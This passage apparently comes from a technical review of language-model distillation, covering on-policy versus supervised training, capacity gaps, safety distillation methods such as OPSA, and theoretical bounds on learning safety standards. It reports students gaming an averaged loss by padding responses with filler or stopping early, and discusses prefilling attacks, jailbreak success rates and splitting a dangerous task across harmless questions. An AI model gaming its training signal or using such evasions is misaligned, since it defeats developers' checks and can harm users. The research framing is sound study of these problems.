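The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only general training on text. The strongest of four teachers, with 4 billion weights and further reinforcement learning, had negative informativeness throughout training and was the least effective. A weaker teacher with 1.7 billion weights also started out negative but recovered, and it produced the best student. The final scores differ less than this suggests, and even the strongest teacher's feedback was useful. Over seven mathematics tests, the student averaged 28.1% with the weaker teacher and 26.7% with the strongest, compared with 4.5% before training and 22.4% after reinforcement learning alone.

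The order of these two teachers reversed with a different student, Qwen3-1.7B, which has the same architecture and number of weights as the base model but has also had post-training. With extreme token scores clipped, it averaged 34.4% on four competition tests with the stronger teacher and 33.4% with the weaker one. The two students have the same policy family, as Li, Yue and colleagues' base and Instruct models did, so the change must come from where training started, although the researchers attribute it to the student's capacity.

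They also found that students could improve their scores without reasoning better. The loss averages $\Delta_t$ over a response, so a wrong 100-token solution whose $\Delta_t$ values sum to −50 averages −0.5. Adding 900 filler tokens with $\Delta_t = 0$ raises the average to −0.05. Some students learned to pad their responses this way, and others learned to stop after a safe opening sentence. Longer training would only have strengthened either habit.

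In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters using reverse KL. The student learned steadily from a teacher in its own model family. With a much larger teacher from another family, training broke down within about 100 steps. The student's scores collapsed, its gradients grew very large and its responses kept getting longer. The teacher gave almost no probability to much of what the student wrote, so nearly all of its feedback was negative.

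Their remedy is to use the same teacher differently. After each token in the student's own response, the program looks up the teacher's most likely next token and trains the student to raise its probability, as SFT would. The texts still come from the student, but the loss is now close to forward KL. They combined this with a reward for correct answers and tested it on a student with 7 billion weights:

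| Training | Average on mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| Reverse KL to the teacher | 25.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 39.5% |
| Reward for correct answers | 43.4% |
| Reward and reverse KL | 41.7% |
| Reward and the teacher's next tokens | 45.6% |

Compared with training on rewards alone, adding the teacher through reverse KL lowered the student's score, while adding the same teacher through its next tokens raised it. The student's capacity and the teacher's knowledge were the same in both rows, so the method must account for the difference.

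Even a related teacher can become less useful as a response gets longer. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) stopped a student at various points in its solutions to competition problems and had a larger teacher finish them. The teacher reached the right answer less often, and its predictions were less confident, when the student's text was longer. A teacher that gives almost equal probability to the possible next tokens gives the student little guidance on which to choose. The results of on-policy distillation improved as the maximum response length rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off near 16,000, and were worse at 39,000.

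### Writing in another model's style

SFT has a different weakness. The student learns to reason in a way that suits the teacher better than it suits the student. Researchers isolated this effect in May 2026 by training adapters for several students on other models' responses to ordinary chat prompts, then testing the students on 200 problems from each of four tests. Most students still followed instructions and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Some became much worse at mathematics, especially at harder problems that need long reasoning.

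Qwen students lost mathematical ability even after learning from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger models, so a weak teacher can't be the only explanation. A line fitted across many teacher-student pairs predicted a substantial loss even when the two models were equally good.

The researchers then trained the damaged students on a small number of chat responses that the same students had written before the damage. This quickly restored most students' mathematical scores. So few responses, not selected to teach mathematics, could hardly have rebuilt the ability to solve olympiad problems. The ability must still have been in the weights, and the extra training only had to bring back the way of writing in which the students could use it. If a shortage of capacity had made the students overwrite their mathematics to make room for the teacher's behaviour, they would have needed to learn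 it again.

Several other tests support this reading:

- Starting a damaged student's solution with a passage from its original self also improved its performance.
- Training on lists of numbers written by another model did much less harm, even though the student found those lists harder to predict than chat responses. Unlikely text is therefore not enough to cause the damage.
- Some students learned from a mixture in which one label accompanied the other model's responses and a second label accompanied ordinary ones. With adapters, they lost mathematical ability only under the first label, so the training had not damaged their weights in general.
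- Qwen3 models that learned only another model's final answers, and then reasoned in their own way before answering, kept more of their ability.

However, a Llama model with 70 billion weights did not recover fully when the researchers trained all its weights instead of an adapter, and reinforcement learning restored only some students. The recovery tests also used students that had learned from a weak teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they are less direct evidence about students trained on a strong one.

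This may explain part of the capacity gap. When distillation lowers a small student's score, as Kajitsuka and colleagues often found, the drop looks like a lack of capacity unless someone checks whether adding a little of the student's own writing would reverse it. On-policy training might avoid some of the problem. When Piskorz and colleagues had a teacher reason in Spanish, nearly all of their students switched to Spanish. The exceptions were students that learned from their own responses with reverse KL, which mostly kept to English because the teacher still gave reasonable probability to English continuations of English text.

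### Safety training on the student's own responses

Safety training often makes a model worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. Part of it could come from imitating another model's style, and part from SFT itself. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Fu, Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two causes with a method called OPSA.

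In OPSA the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction in its prompt. The instruction steers the copy towards refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The student generates its own responses without the instruction in its prompt, and training moves its probability for each token towards the copy's, using an equal mix of forward and reverse KL. The student thus learns to behave without the instruction as the copy does with it.

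The student's safety depends a good deal on the choice of instruction. The researchers wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe response from the frozen model into a safe one. They then trained three models with each of three instructions, whose rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, instructions with higher rates produced safer students.

They compared OPSA with two kinds of SFT on prompts from SafeChain. One used SafeChain's original responses, which a larger model had written. The other used the method from *ThinkSafe*, in which the student writes its own responses under an instruction to refuse, and a classifier removes the unsafe ones. The safety score is 100 minus the average of five percentages, three for harmful responses and two for refusals of harmless requests.

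| Student | Before | SFT, larger model's responses | SFT, student's own responses | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 59.8 | 71.0 | 82.7 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 70.4 | 75.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 83.3 | 79.3 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 55.8 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| R1-Distill, 8 billion | 67.0 | 78.9 | 90.8 | 93.1 |

OPSA's gain over SFT on the student's own responses was largest for the R1-Distill model with 1.5 billion weights, at 8.85 points, and smallest for Qwen3-8B, at 0.30. The R1-Distill model scored 69.2 after SFT and 78.1 after OPSA, so the SFT score was not the limit of what its weights could express. Nearly half of its gain came from one test of harmless requests, where wrongful refusals fell from 27.0% to 8.7%. The share of harmful responses also fell, from 42.0% to 32.3%, but the model was still unsafe.

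The safety tax also shrank. The five students' average reasoning score was 68.3% before safety training, 63.8% after SFT on the larger model's responses, 64.8% after SFT on the students' own responses, and 67.9% after OPSA. SFT on the students' own responses raised safety a great deal but recovered only about a point of reasoning, and OPSA recovered most of the rest.

Fu and colleagues credit this to on-policy training. Their comparison with SFT on the student's own responses holds the source of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of passes fixed, and trains all the weights in both cases. This rules out a larger model's style or a restrictive adapter as the reason for the difference. But three things still change together:

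- SFT learns from fixed responses, and OPSA from new ones that the student writes during training.
- SFT raises the probability of one written token at a time, while OPSA matches the teacher's probabilities with a mix of forward and reverse KL.
- OPSA uses the best of 30 instructions, while the SFT responses come from the refusal instruction in *ThinkSafe*.

Any of these could account for much of the 8.85 points. The results with different instructions suggest the third is important, and Piskorz and colleagues' experiments suggest the loss may matter more than who writes the responses. A cleaner test would have the frozen copy write responses under OPSA's chosen instruction, then train the student on them with the same loss. If the gain remained, on-policy training would not be the cause.

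The results for prefilling attacks do fit the on-policy explanation well. In these attacks, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant response and the model continues from there. A student trained on its own responses has already encountered such openings in training and learned how the teacher would continue them. Replacing SFT with OPSA cut the attack's success rate from 14.3% to 3.6% on the smaller R1-Distill model, and to zero on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Results for other attacks were mixed. Human-written jailbreak prompts succeeded more often after OPSA than after SFT against both R1-Distill models, and an attack that repeatedly revises its prompt succeeded more often against three of the five students.

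On-policy distillation may work better for refusals than for long reasoning. Fu and colleagues found that the teacher and the untrained student differed most within the first 10 tokens of a response and much less after the first 30. The teacher's signal is still reliable that early, whereas in Liu, Lou and colleagues' experiments it faded over thousands of tokens. The method would not have this advantage for an assistant that goes wrong late in a long task, after many steps of its own.

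## Whether the student must copy the teacher or only meet the same safety standard

A student cannot exactly copy a teacher whose policy is outside the family of policies the student can represent. But a developer who wants a safe student needs only that this family contain a safe policy and that training on the teacher's demonstrations lead the student to it.

Let $r(x, y)$ be 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ is safe and 0 otherwise. A policy's score $V(\pi)$ is its average $r$, the share of its responses that are safe. A student copies its teacher if it gives every response the same probability as the teacher. It meets the safety standard if it puts its probability on safe responses, whichever ones they are. The toy student with $x$ fixed at 0 was as safe as its teacher without ever copying it.

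A sensible safety standard also counts refusing a harmless request as a failure, so a student that copies its teacher faithfully can end up worse than it was before training. In one set-up in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a Gemma-3 student refused 10% of harmless requests before training and its teacher refused 32%. Copying would have made the student refuse more of them, so the researchers changed the prompt template until the student refused more than the teacher (19.5% for the student, 12% for the teacher).

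SafeSteer is a more extreme case because its teacher was built only to refuse. When Li and colleagues gave 805 harmless instructions to the teacher and its students, the teacher refused nearly all of them. The students, which had learned only the teacher's probabilities for 50 chosen tokens, did not refuse excessively.

### Different responses, similar scores

Most guarantees for imitation work through the distance between the two policies. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. The safe responses are one such set, so

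$$V(\pi_T) - V(\pi_S) \le D_{TV}(\pi_T, \pi_S).$$

If the family contains the teacher, training can reduce the right-hand side to zero. Otherwise, the guarantee cannot go below the distance between the teacher and the nearest student policy. An algorithm by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues that looks for the policy closest to the teacher has the same kind of limit. Part of its bound is proportional to the distance of the nearest student policy, and more demonstrations cannot remove that part.

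Zhang and colleagues measured how pessimistic such guarantees can be. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 692 billion weights, and the student was an 8-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on the teacher's responses. Each model wrote 840 solutions to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

| What the researchers compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Lengths of responses | 29.99% |
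| Use of "wait" | 29.12% |
| Use of "thus" | 24.88% |
| Use of "maybe" | 23.29% |
| Use of "alternatively" | 6.20% |
| Correct answers | 5.46% |

For the first row, they sorted responses by length into 5,000-token bins and computed the distance between the student's and teacher's distributions over those bins. Binning cannot increase the distance, so the full policies are at least 30% apart. A guarantee based on that distance would therefore not rule out the student scoring 30 points below the teacher, though it actually scored 5.46 points below.

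The guarantee is correct, because for some standards the whole distance counts. For example, a standard that accepted only certain lengths of response could produce a 30-point gap between these two models. Whether a difference in style matters depends on $r$, and Zhang and colleagues measured only correctness. Dropping the word "wait" probably doesn't make a student less safe, but dropping its teacher's warnings might.

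### When the teacher rarely shows a response the student can give

Even if the family contains a perfectly safe policy, a teacher outside the family can make that policy expensive to find. The cost depends on the coverage coefficient,

$$C = \sup_{x, y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best-in-family policy. If $\pi^*$ always gives a certain response and the teacher gives it once in 200 times, $C$ is at least 200. If the teacher is itself the best policy in the family, $C$ is 1.

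Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues concerns any method that learns only from $N$ fixed demonstrations, SFT included. For every such method there is a problem on which the teacher scores 1, some policy in Π also scores 1, and yet the trained student's expected shortfall is at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{1, \; \frac{C \log|\Pi|}{N}\right\}.$$

The proof builds a problem where most demonstrations are useless to the student. In a safety version of this problem, the student receives several kinds of borderline medical request. For each kind, it can give either a stock refusal or a stock answer, only one of which is safe. For example, it should refuse to say how much of a drug is fatal but answer a question about first aid. The teacher nearly always writes an expert response that is safe but that the student cannot produce. With probability $1/C$, it gives the safe stock response instead.

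An expert response contains no information about which stock response is safe, so the student has to guess for each kind of request until the teacher happens to give the stock response. Each way of assigning refusal or answer to the kinds of request is a separate policy, so $\log|\Pi|$ is proportional to the number of kinds. In the proof, most kinds have a probability of only about $C/N$ each, so after $N$ demonstrations the student still has not seen the stock response for a fixed fraction of them.

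Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of request and $C = 200$. Each demonstration has a 1 in 2,000 chance of settling any given kind. The student guesses correctly half the time on kinds that remain unsettled, so its expected share of safe responses is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^N.$$

| Demonstrations | Stock response every time | 1 time in 20 | 1 time in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
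| 22 | 0.951 | 0.552 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.697 | 0.524 |
| 460 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.603 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.697 |
| 4,600 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.950 |

To be safe 95% of the time, the student needs 22 demonstrations from a teacher that always gives the stock response, but about 4,600 from a teacher that gives it only once in 200 times.

The results alone are easy to misread. After 1,000 demonstrations, the student in the last column scores about 70% and cannot reproduce 199 out of every 200 responses it was trained on, so it looks as if it lacks capacity. But its score keeps rising with more demonstrations, so it also looks as if it lacks data. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' scheme would count the loss as finite-sample error because unlimited demonstrations remove it, although the student needs so many only because it cannot write what the teacher usually writes. A larger student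 would need fewer demonstrations here, and so would the same student if the developer told the teacher to give stock responses.

The factor of 200 is a worst case. The proof assumes that learning how to respond safely to one kind of request gives no information about the others, whereas a real student generalises between similar requests and may have already learned that a stock refusal is safe. The coefficient also treats every wording as a separate response. The refusal a student is most likely to give might have a teacher probability of one in a billion only because the teacher words its refusals differently, which would make $C$ very large even though the two refusals are equally safe. Zhang and colleagues did not measure $C$ for real models, so the theorem shows how a capacity gap can create a need for data but does not predict how much data a particular student needs.

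### Letting the teacher score the student's attempts

On-policy distillation avoids this problem because the student tries the responses it can give. In the medical example, it writes one of the two stock responses and the training program looks up the teacher's probability for it, which is 0.005 for the safe response and 0 for the other. A single attempt therefore shows which response is safe for that kind of request. The student reaches 95% after about 22 scored attempts instead of 4,600 demonstrations, as in the first column of the table.

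In general, the student maximises the average of some function $f$ of the teacher's probability over its own responses:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(\pi_T(y \mid x))\big].$$

Ordinary on-policy distillation uses the logarithm for $f$ and adds a term that rewards variety. A high $J$ does not by itself make a student safe, since the teacher's probabilities also reflect style, length and much else. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the signal into three parts,

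$$f(\pi_T(y \mid x)) = \alpha\, r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x).$$

The first part increases with safety, and $\alpha > 0$ sets its strength. The residual $h$ contains everything else that affects the probability the teacher gives a response, and $b$ depends only on the prompt.

Their alignment condition applies to every policy in Π whose $J$ is no more than $\varepsilon$ below that of $\pi^*$. It requires the average $h$ of each such policy to exceed that of $\pi^*$ by at most some $\delta$. In other words, an unsafe student must not be able to make up for its lost safety by appealing to the teacher's other preferences. Theorem 2 then states that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the highest $J$ in the family satisfies

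$$V(\pi) \ge V(\pi^*) - \frac{\varepsilon + \delta}{\alpha}.$$

The proof takes only a few lines. The $J$ of any policy is $\alpha$ times its $V$, plus its average $h$, plus the average $b$. Subtracting the student's $J$ from that of $\pi^*$ cancels $b$ and leaves

$$\alpha\big(V(\pi^*) - V(\pi)\big) = \big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi} h - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*} h\big) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

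If $\alpha$ is 2, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and $\delta$ is 0.04, the student is at most 3 percentage points less safe than the best policy in its family, no matter how much its responses differ from the teacher's.

Zhang and colleagues describe two situations that satisfy the condition. In one, $h$ is small compared with $\alpha$, so the teacher's probabilities follow safety closely. In the other, $h$ may be large, but the student cannot act on it. For example, a teacher might prefer short solutions when every student policy that solves the problems needs long ones. The good student policies then differ little in how well they satisfy the teacher's preference.

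Theorem 3 covers the number of attempts that the teacher has to score. It analyses a simple algorithm that draws $N$ responses from the starting model, looks up the teacher's signal for each and reweights them to estimate the $J$ of every policy in the family. It then subtracts a penalty from policies whose responses the starting model rarely gives, because those estimates are unreliable. With probability at least $1 - \delta'$, the chosen policy's $J$ falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most the order of

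$$\sqrt{\frac{C_2 B^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta')}{N}} + \frac{C_\infty B \log(|\Pi|/\delta')}{N},$$

where $B$ limits the size of the signal. Both coverage coefficients, $C_2$ and $C_\infty$, compare $\pi^*$ with the starting model instead of the teacher. If the starting model gives each stock response half the time, both are 2, and it no longer matters that the teacher gives the safe one only once in 200 times.

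This is an advantage only if the starting model already gives safe responses fairly often. If it gives one in 100,000 attempts, $C_\infty$ is 100,000 and learning from the teacher's rare demonstrations would be more efficient. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness when a model almost never produces the desired behaviour. The square-root term also shrinks slowly, since halving it takes four times as many attempts.

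Shang and colleagues compared methods of safety training using a safety-pretrained teacher and a student of the same size. On-policy distillation brought the student closest to the teacher's resistance to attacks, while training on the teacher's own responses sometimes left it less resistant than ordinary safety training did. This fits the theory, but because the models were the same size, it is unclear whether the teacher's behavior was beyond what the student could represent.

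### How a safe teacher can mislead

The alignment condition can fail badly even when the teacher is almost perfectly safe. Suppose a teacher is asked for help breaking into a network. It gives a detailed refusal 98.9% of the time, complies 1% of the time and gives a blunt refusal 0.1% of the time. If the student cannot write the detailed refusal, minimising reverse KL makes it split its probability between the other two responses in the teacher's ratio of ten to one, so it complies 91% of the time. This happens even though the family contains a perfectly safe student, one that always refuses bluntly.

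With the logarithm for $f$, the signal is −4.6 for compliance and −6.9 for the blunt refusal, so the residual $h$ is higher for compliance by $\alpha + 2.3$. For any $\alpha$, the bound in Theorem 2 allows a loss of more than 1, so it guarantees nothing. SFT on the demonstrations that the student can write would fail in the same way, because ten of them comply for each one that refuses bluntly. A developer could filter out the unsafe demonstrations, but then the student could give only about one in 1,000 of the remaining responses, which is again the problem in Theorem 1.

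Real teachers can mislead in less obvious ways. *EOPSA* (2026) describes two faults in the training signal when the teacher is, as in OPSA, a copy of the student with extra instructions. The instructions change the copy's style as well as its safety, so many of its corrections concern tokens irrelevant to safety. And once the student has begun an unsafe response, the teacher's guidance on later tokens collapses. In Theorem 2's terms, the change of style adds to $h$ and the collapse lowers $\alpha$. Fu and colleagues likewise found that OPSA's safety signal is concentrated in certain words and in the first few tokens.

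Zhang and colleagues checked their condition on the two equally large teachers, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which had raised the student's competition scores by 7.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had raised the same student's scores by 2.1 points. To estimate the bound in Theorem 2 for each teacher, they saved the student every ten steps over three runs per teacher, which gave 162 versions. They treated these versions as the whole policy family, drew 600 responses from each, and looked for versions that gave poor answers but had high probability under a teacher. The estimated bound was smaller for Skywork at every $\varepsilon$ they tried.

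That agrees with the theorem, but two teachers are a small sample, and 162 versions from the same six runs represent only a narrow part of a policy family. The estimate also requires the correct answers and trained students, so it explains the better result but would not help a developer choose a teacher in advance.

### Learning the standard instead of the teacher

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the standard $r$ belongs to a known class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate standards, but does not assume that the teacher belongs to any particular family of policies. If the teacher always meets the standard, the number of demonstrations needed grows with $\log|\mathcal{R}|$, regardless of how many acceptable responses there are or how the teacher chooses among them.

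In this setting, a student may be unable to match the teacher even when it can easily do well. If every response to every prompt is acceptable, the student scores 1 without any demonstrations. But it could not learn from any number of demonstrations how the teacher chooses its responses to new prompts.

Maximising likelihood, as SFT does, can fail here. Suppose there are two candidate standards, a strict one that accepts only refusals and a lenient one that accepts both refusal and compliance. The strict one is correct, and the teacher always refuses. Every demonstration is consistent with both standards, so a policy that memorises the demonstrations and complies on all other prompts has the highest possible likelihood.

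Restricting the student to one policy per standard does not solve this. Suppose each policy gives equal probability to every response its standard accepts. The correct standard accepts 101 responses and a wrong one accepts 100, and the only response they share is the refusal that the teacher always gives. That refusal has a probability of 1/100 under the wrong standard's policy and 1/101 under the correct one's. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the wrong standard however many demonstrations there are, and the student is safe 1% of the time.

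These examples refute a general guarantee, but they do not show that SFT usually fails. A real language model could learn to repeat the teacher's refusal, and it tends somewhat to treat new prompts like the ones it was trained on.

The method that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps a weight for each candidate standard, starting at 1. For a teacher that is always right, it repeats these steps:

1. For a new prompt, give the response whose supporting standards have the largest total weight.
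2. Look at the teacher's response, and set the weight of every standard that rejects it to zero.
3. Double the weight of every remaining standard that rejects the student's response.

The third step works even though nobody tells the student whether its response was wrong, because the total weight never increases. The step sets the weight of standards that accept only the student's response to zero and doubles the weight of those that accept only the teacher's. Since the student chose the response with the most support, the weight removed is at least as large as the weight added. Each real mistake doubles the weight of the correct standard, which cannot exceed the initial total of $|\mathcal{R}|$, so after $M$ mistakes, $2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|$. With 1,024 candidate standards, the student makes at most 10 mistakes, whereas a majority vote without the doubling can make at least 511.

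The doubling method chooses among all possible responses, not only those from a restricted family. The student therefore doesn't need to be able to represent the teacher, but the method assumes that it can produce whichever response wins the vote. A small model might learn the standard and still be unable to write a response that meets it.

### Teachers that make mistakes

A student learns less from each demonstration when the teacher is sometimes wrong. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one safe and one unsafe, and the teacher gives the safe one 52% of the time. To do about as well, the student has to find out which response is more common, and detecting a lead that small takes thousands of demonstrations. In general, coming within $\varepsilon$ of an imperfect teacher's score can take a number of demonstrations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon$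 for a perfect teacher.

Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that this difference disappears if the student may return two or more responses and only the best one counts. The student in the example can return both, and one of them is sure to be safe. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, going from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ reduces the requirement from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100, before other factors. Returning $k$ responses also reduces the part of the requirement that depends on $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ by a factor of $\log k$. If the student has to do well by every standard in the class at once, this further reduction can vanish, but the $1/\varepsilon$ rate remains.

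For safety, the result depends on who chooses among the responses, because a user who receives one safe and one unsafe response has still received an unsafe one. The saving holds only if a reliable checker reviews the responses first and passes only a safe one to the user. Chakraborty and Ma leave open the effect of an imperfect checker.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study errors that enter token by token. A clean teacher $\pi^*_T$ would behave well, but the student only has access to a noisy version that, at each token, follows

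$$(1-\eta)\,\pi^*_T + \eta\,\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is a source of errors and $\eta$ is their rate. The aim is to match the clean teacher, so a good student ends up better than the teacher it learned from. The analysis assumes that the student's family contains the clean teacher, which separates the effect of noise from that of a capacity gap.

If a noisy teacher's demonstrations are fixed in advance, the number needed can grow by a factor of $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, where $\eta$ is the teacher's error rate per token and $H$ is the length of the response in tokens. At an error rate of 1%, the factor is about 1.25 for a 20-token refusal and about 24,000 for a 1,000-token response. Only about one 1,000-token response in 23,000 would contain no error, and in the worst case the text after an error gives no information about what the teacher would have written without errors. If the noisy teacher instead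 responds to the student's own partial responses, the amount of data needed grows with at most the square of the length.

The experiments show a similar contrast. In one, small transformers were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step, using a teacher that had a 20% chance of error at each token and wrote only random tokens after its first error. Students trained with SFT or standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions. Students trained with two variants based on the theory, in which the student always writes its most likely token instead of sampling, reached perfect accuracy.

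In another experiment, the teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights and the student had 270 million. The teacher solved about 60% of school mathematics problems when sampled normally. The researchers then raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until the teacher solved none. The student then learned only when trained with the reverse-KL variant. A higher temperature brings token probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the teacher's probabilities can still be informative when its written solutions are wrong.

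The results are less reassuring about unsafe teachers, whose errors are rarely random. A teacher that complies whenever a request is framed as fiction makes the same mistake every time, and the student cannot tell it from intended behaviour. Sriraman and colleagues show that even a clean teacher with one fixed response may be impossible to identify if the noise is unknown and unrestricted. Their guarantee for unknown noise holds only if errors are not too common and are spread over many different tokens.

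### Whether a safety standard is simple enough

The approach of Joshi and colleagues saves demonstrations only if $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is small. For a teacher that always meets the standard, they prove that the student's shortfall after $m$ demonstrations is at most

$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal{R}| + 12\log(2/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The table gives the number of demonstrations that would guarantee a shortfall of at most 1 percentage point with 95% confidence.

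| What the standard could be | $\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert$ | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,024 candidates | 6.9 | 16,000 |
| Any selection from 30 written rules | 21 | 38,000 |
| Any program of one kilobyte | 5,500 | 8.9 million |
| Any classifier with a billion 32-bit weights | 22 billion | 35 trillion |

A safety classifier with a billion parameters is a plausible way to represent a standard, but the class of such classifiers is far larger than the family of policies a small adapter can represent, so assuming only that one of them is correct gains nothing. The algorithm would also be impossible to run in its simple form, because it stores one weight for every candidate. If each candidate were instead a subset of 30 rules, the algorithm would need about a billion weights, which is feasible.

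Developers often have written rules. *PolicyAlign* uses them directly as the standard, and STAR-1 came with a set for each of its eight categories of harm. But a rule such as "give no meaningful help with a weapon" is short only because it assumes the reader already knows what counts as meaningful help. If a fixed model judges whether a response breaks each rule, the uncertainty about which rules apply may be small, but any uncertainty about the judge makes $\mathcal{R}$ large again. If the developer trusts both the rules and the judge completely, $\mathcal{R}$ has a single member, and the student could train against it without any demonstrations.

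Some safety standards cannot be written as $r(x, y)$. An attacker can divide a dangerous task into questions that are each harmless to answer, so every response passes even though the conversations together violate the standard. Scoring whole conversations would help, unless the attacker spreads the questions across several accounts.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves that in tasks with many steps, knowing the standard $r$ exactly is not enough if the student does not know what its actions lead to. In the proof, the first action decides whether the task ends well, and the correct choice depends on the starting situation. A student that has never seen the teacher act in a given situation cannot work out the right action from the standard alone. Similarly, an assistant may know that it must not delete a user's files but not know that a certain clean-up command will delete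 them.

This difficulty does not arise when the model only writes text, because each token is just added to the response. For an agent that uses tools, the paper replaces the class of standards with a class of functions. Each function predicts how well the task will end if the student takes a given action and the teacher then takes over. These functions contain information about consequences that $r$ lacks. If the class contains the correct function, the student can learn by consulting the teacher in situations that the student itself reaches. Fixed demonstrations are still not enough unless they cover the situations where the decision matters.

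## Whether demonstrations can add knowledge, skills and reasoning steps

An assistant may lack a fact, such as that a clean-up command deletes files. Or it may know what every command does but lack the skill to track which files remain after twenty of them. A teacher that has both the fact and the skill will use them in its demonstrations, but the student may learn only to write similar responses. Whether it also gains the fact or the skill depends partly on the training loss and partly on how much of the reasoning the demonstrations show.

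### Random tables as facts, trees as skills

Most benchmarks mix facts and skills, and nobody can list everything a pretrained model already knows. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) avoids both problems by inventing the facts. Each fact is a table that assigns a random digit to each of the 100 pairs of digits, so a model cannot work out a missing entry from the others. To combine two four-digit numbers, the model looks up each pair of corresponding digits in turn. Under one table, 1234 and 5678 give 9025, because 1 and 5 give 9, 2 and 6 give 0, and so on. The prompt names the table but does not show it.

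The skill is using intermediate results in the right order. Write $a \circ_k b$ for combining $a$ and $b$ with table $k$. A chain and a tree can use the same tables and the same number of steps:

$$\text{chain: } ((a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c) \circ_3 d \qquad\qquad \text{tree: } (a \circ_1 b) \circ_3 (c \circ_2 d)$$

In the chain, each step uses the previous step's result. In the tree, the model has to work out the second bracket and then go back to the first bracket's result. The main tests had seven steps, and the models wrote out every step before answering.

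Tang and Yang used four models with between 0.6 and 7 billion weights. They first trained each one on 20 tables and on chains. The resulting student solved chains reliably but almost no trees, and it had never seen five further tables. They then made four teachers from it:

- The facts teacher also learned the five held-out tables.
- The skills teacher also learned trees, using only the 20 familiar tables.
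- The combined teacher learned both.
- The control teacher was an unchanged copy of the student.

Each teacher taught a fresh copy of the student by on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The table shows the average over the four models. The tree shapes appeared in neither the teacher's training nor the student's.

| Teacher | Test | First answer correct | Any of 32 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
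| Skills | Trees of unseen shape | 79.10% | 88.11% |
| Facts | Single look-ups in held-out tables | 13.12% | 15.74% |
| Facts | Chains of held-out look-ups | 0.54% | 2.58% |

The control teacher's students solved 0.72% of the trees and 0.03% of the single look-ups, so the skill transferred well and the facts poorly. The combined teacher's students showed the same pattern.

A lack of capacity cannot explain this. Each teacher was the starting student plus a rank-16 adapter, and each student trained an adapter of the same rank on the same starting weights. The student could therefore represent the policy of the facts teacher, which answered every held-out look-up correctly. A shortage of data is also unlikely to be the cause, which leaves the training method. The 20,000 training prompts required each of the 500 held-out entries about 450 times on average, and the student went through the prompts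 three times.

The scoring makes the failure look more complete than it was. A look-up counts as correct only if all four digits are right. If a student had learned 57.5% of the entries, spread evenly over the tables, it would score $0.575^4 \approx 0.109$, which is what the student with 4 billion weights scored. One of its errors, 0135 instead of 8135, had only one wrong digit. It may have learned about half of the entries. The low score on chains is little further evidence of failure, since a student that gets one look-up in eight right will rarely get seven in a row.

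### The effect of the loss

To find the cause, Tang and Yang varied the direction of the KL divergence and the source of the training text separately, using two of the models. These are their scores on single look-ups in the held-out tables:

| Student | Reverse KL, student's text | Forward KL, student's text | Forward KL, teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.95% | 54.10% | 54.05% |
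| Gemma-2-2B | 32.95% | 94.10% | 93.00% |

Forward KL restored nearly all of the factual transfer in Gemma and about half in Qwen, regardless of who wrote the text. On trees, however, the direction of the KL divergence hardly mattered for Qwen, which solved 76.8% of unseen ones after reverse KL and 76.4% after forward KL. Training on the student's own text made correct solutions more probable in both models under both losses.

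Tang and Yang attribute the factual failure to reverse KL's weak pull towards tokens that the student almost never produces. But their students spread their probability over digits that they could not tell apart, and in that case reverse and forward KL pull with similar strength. If a student gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.1, and the teacher gives the right one 0.991 and the others 0.001 each, the gradient on the right digit's logit is −0.62 under reverse KL and −0.89 under forward KL. The reverse KL also levelled off above zero during training, so there was still a penalty that the students failed to reduce.

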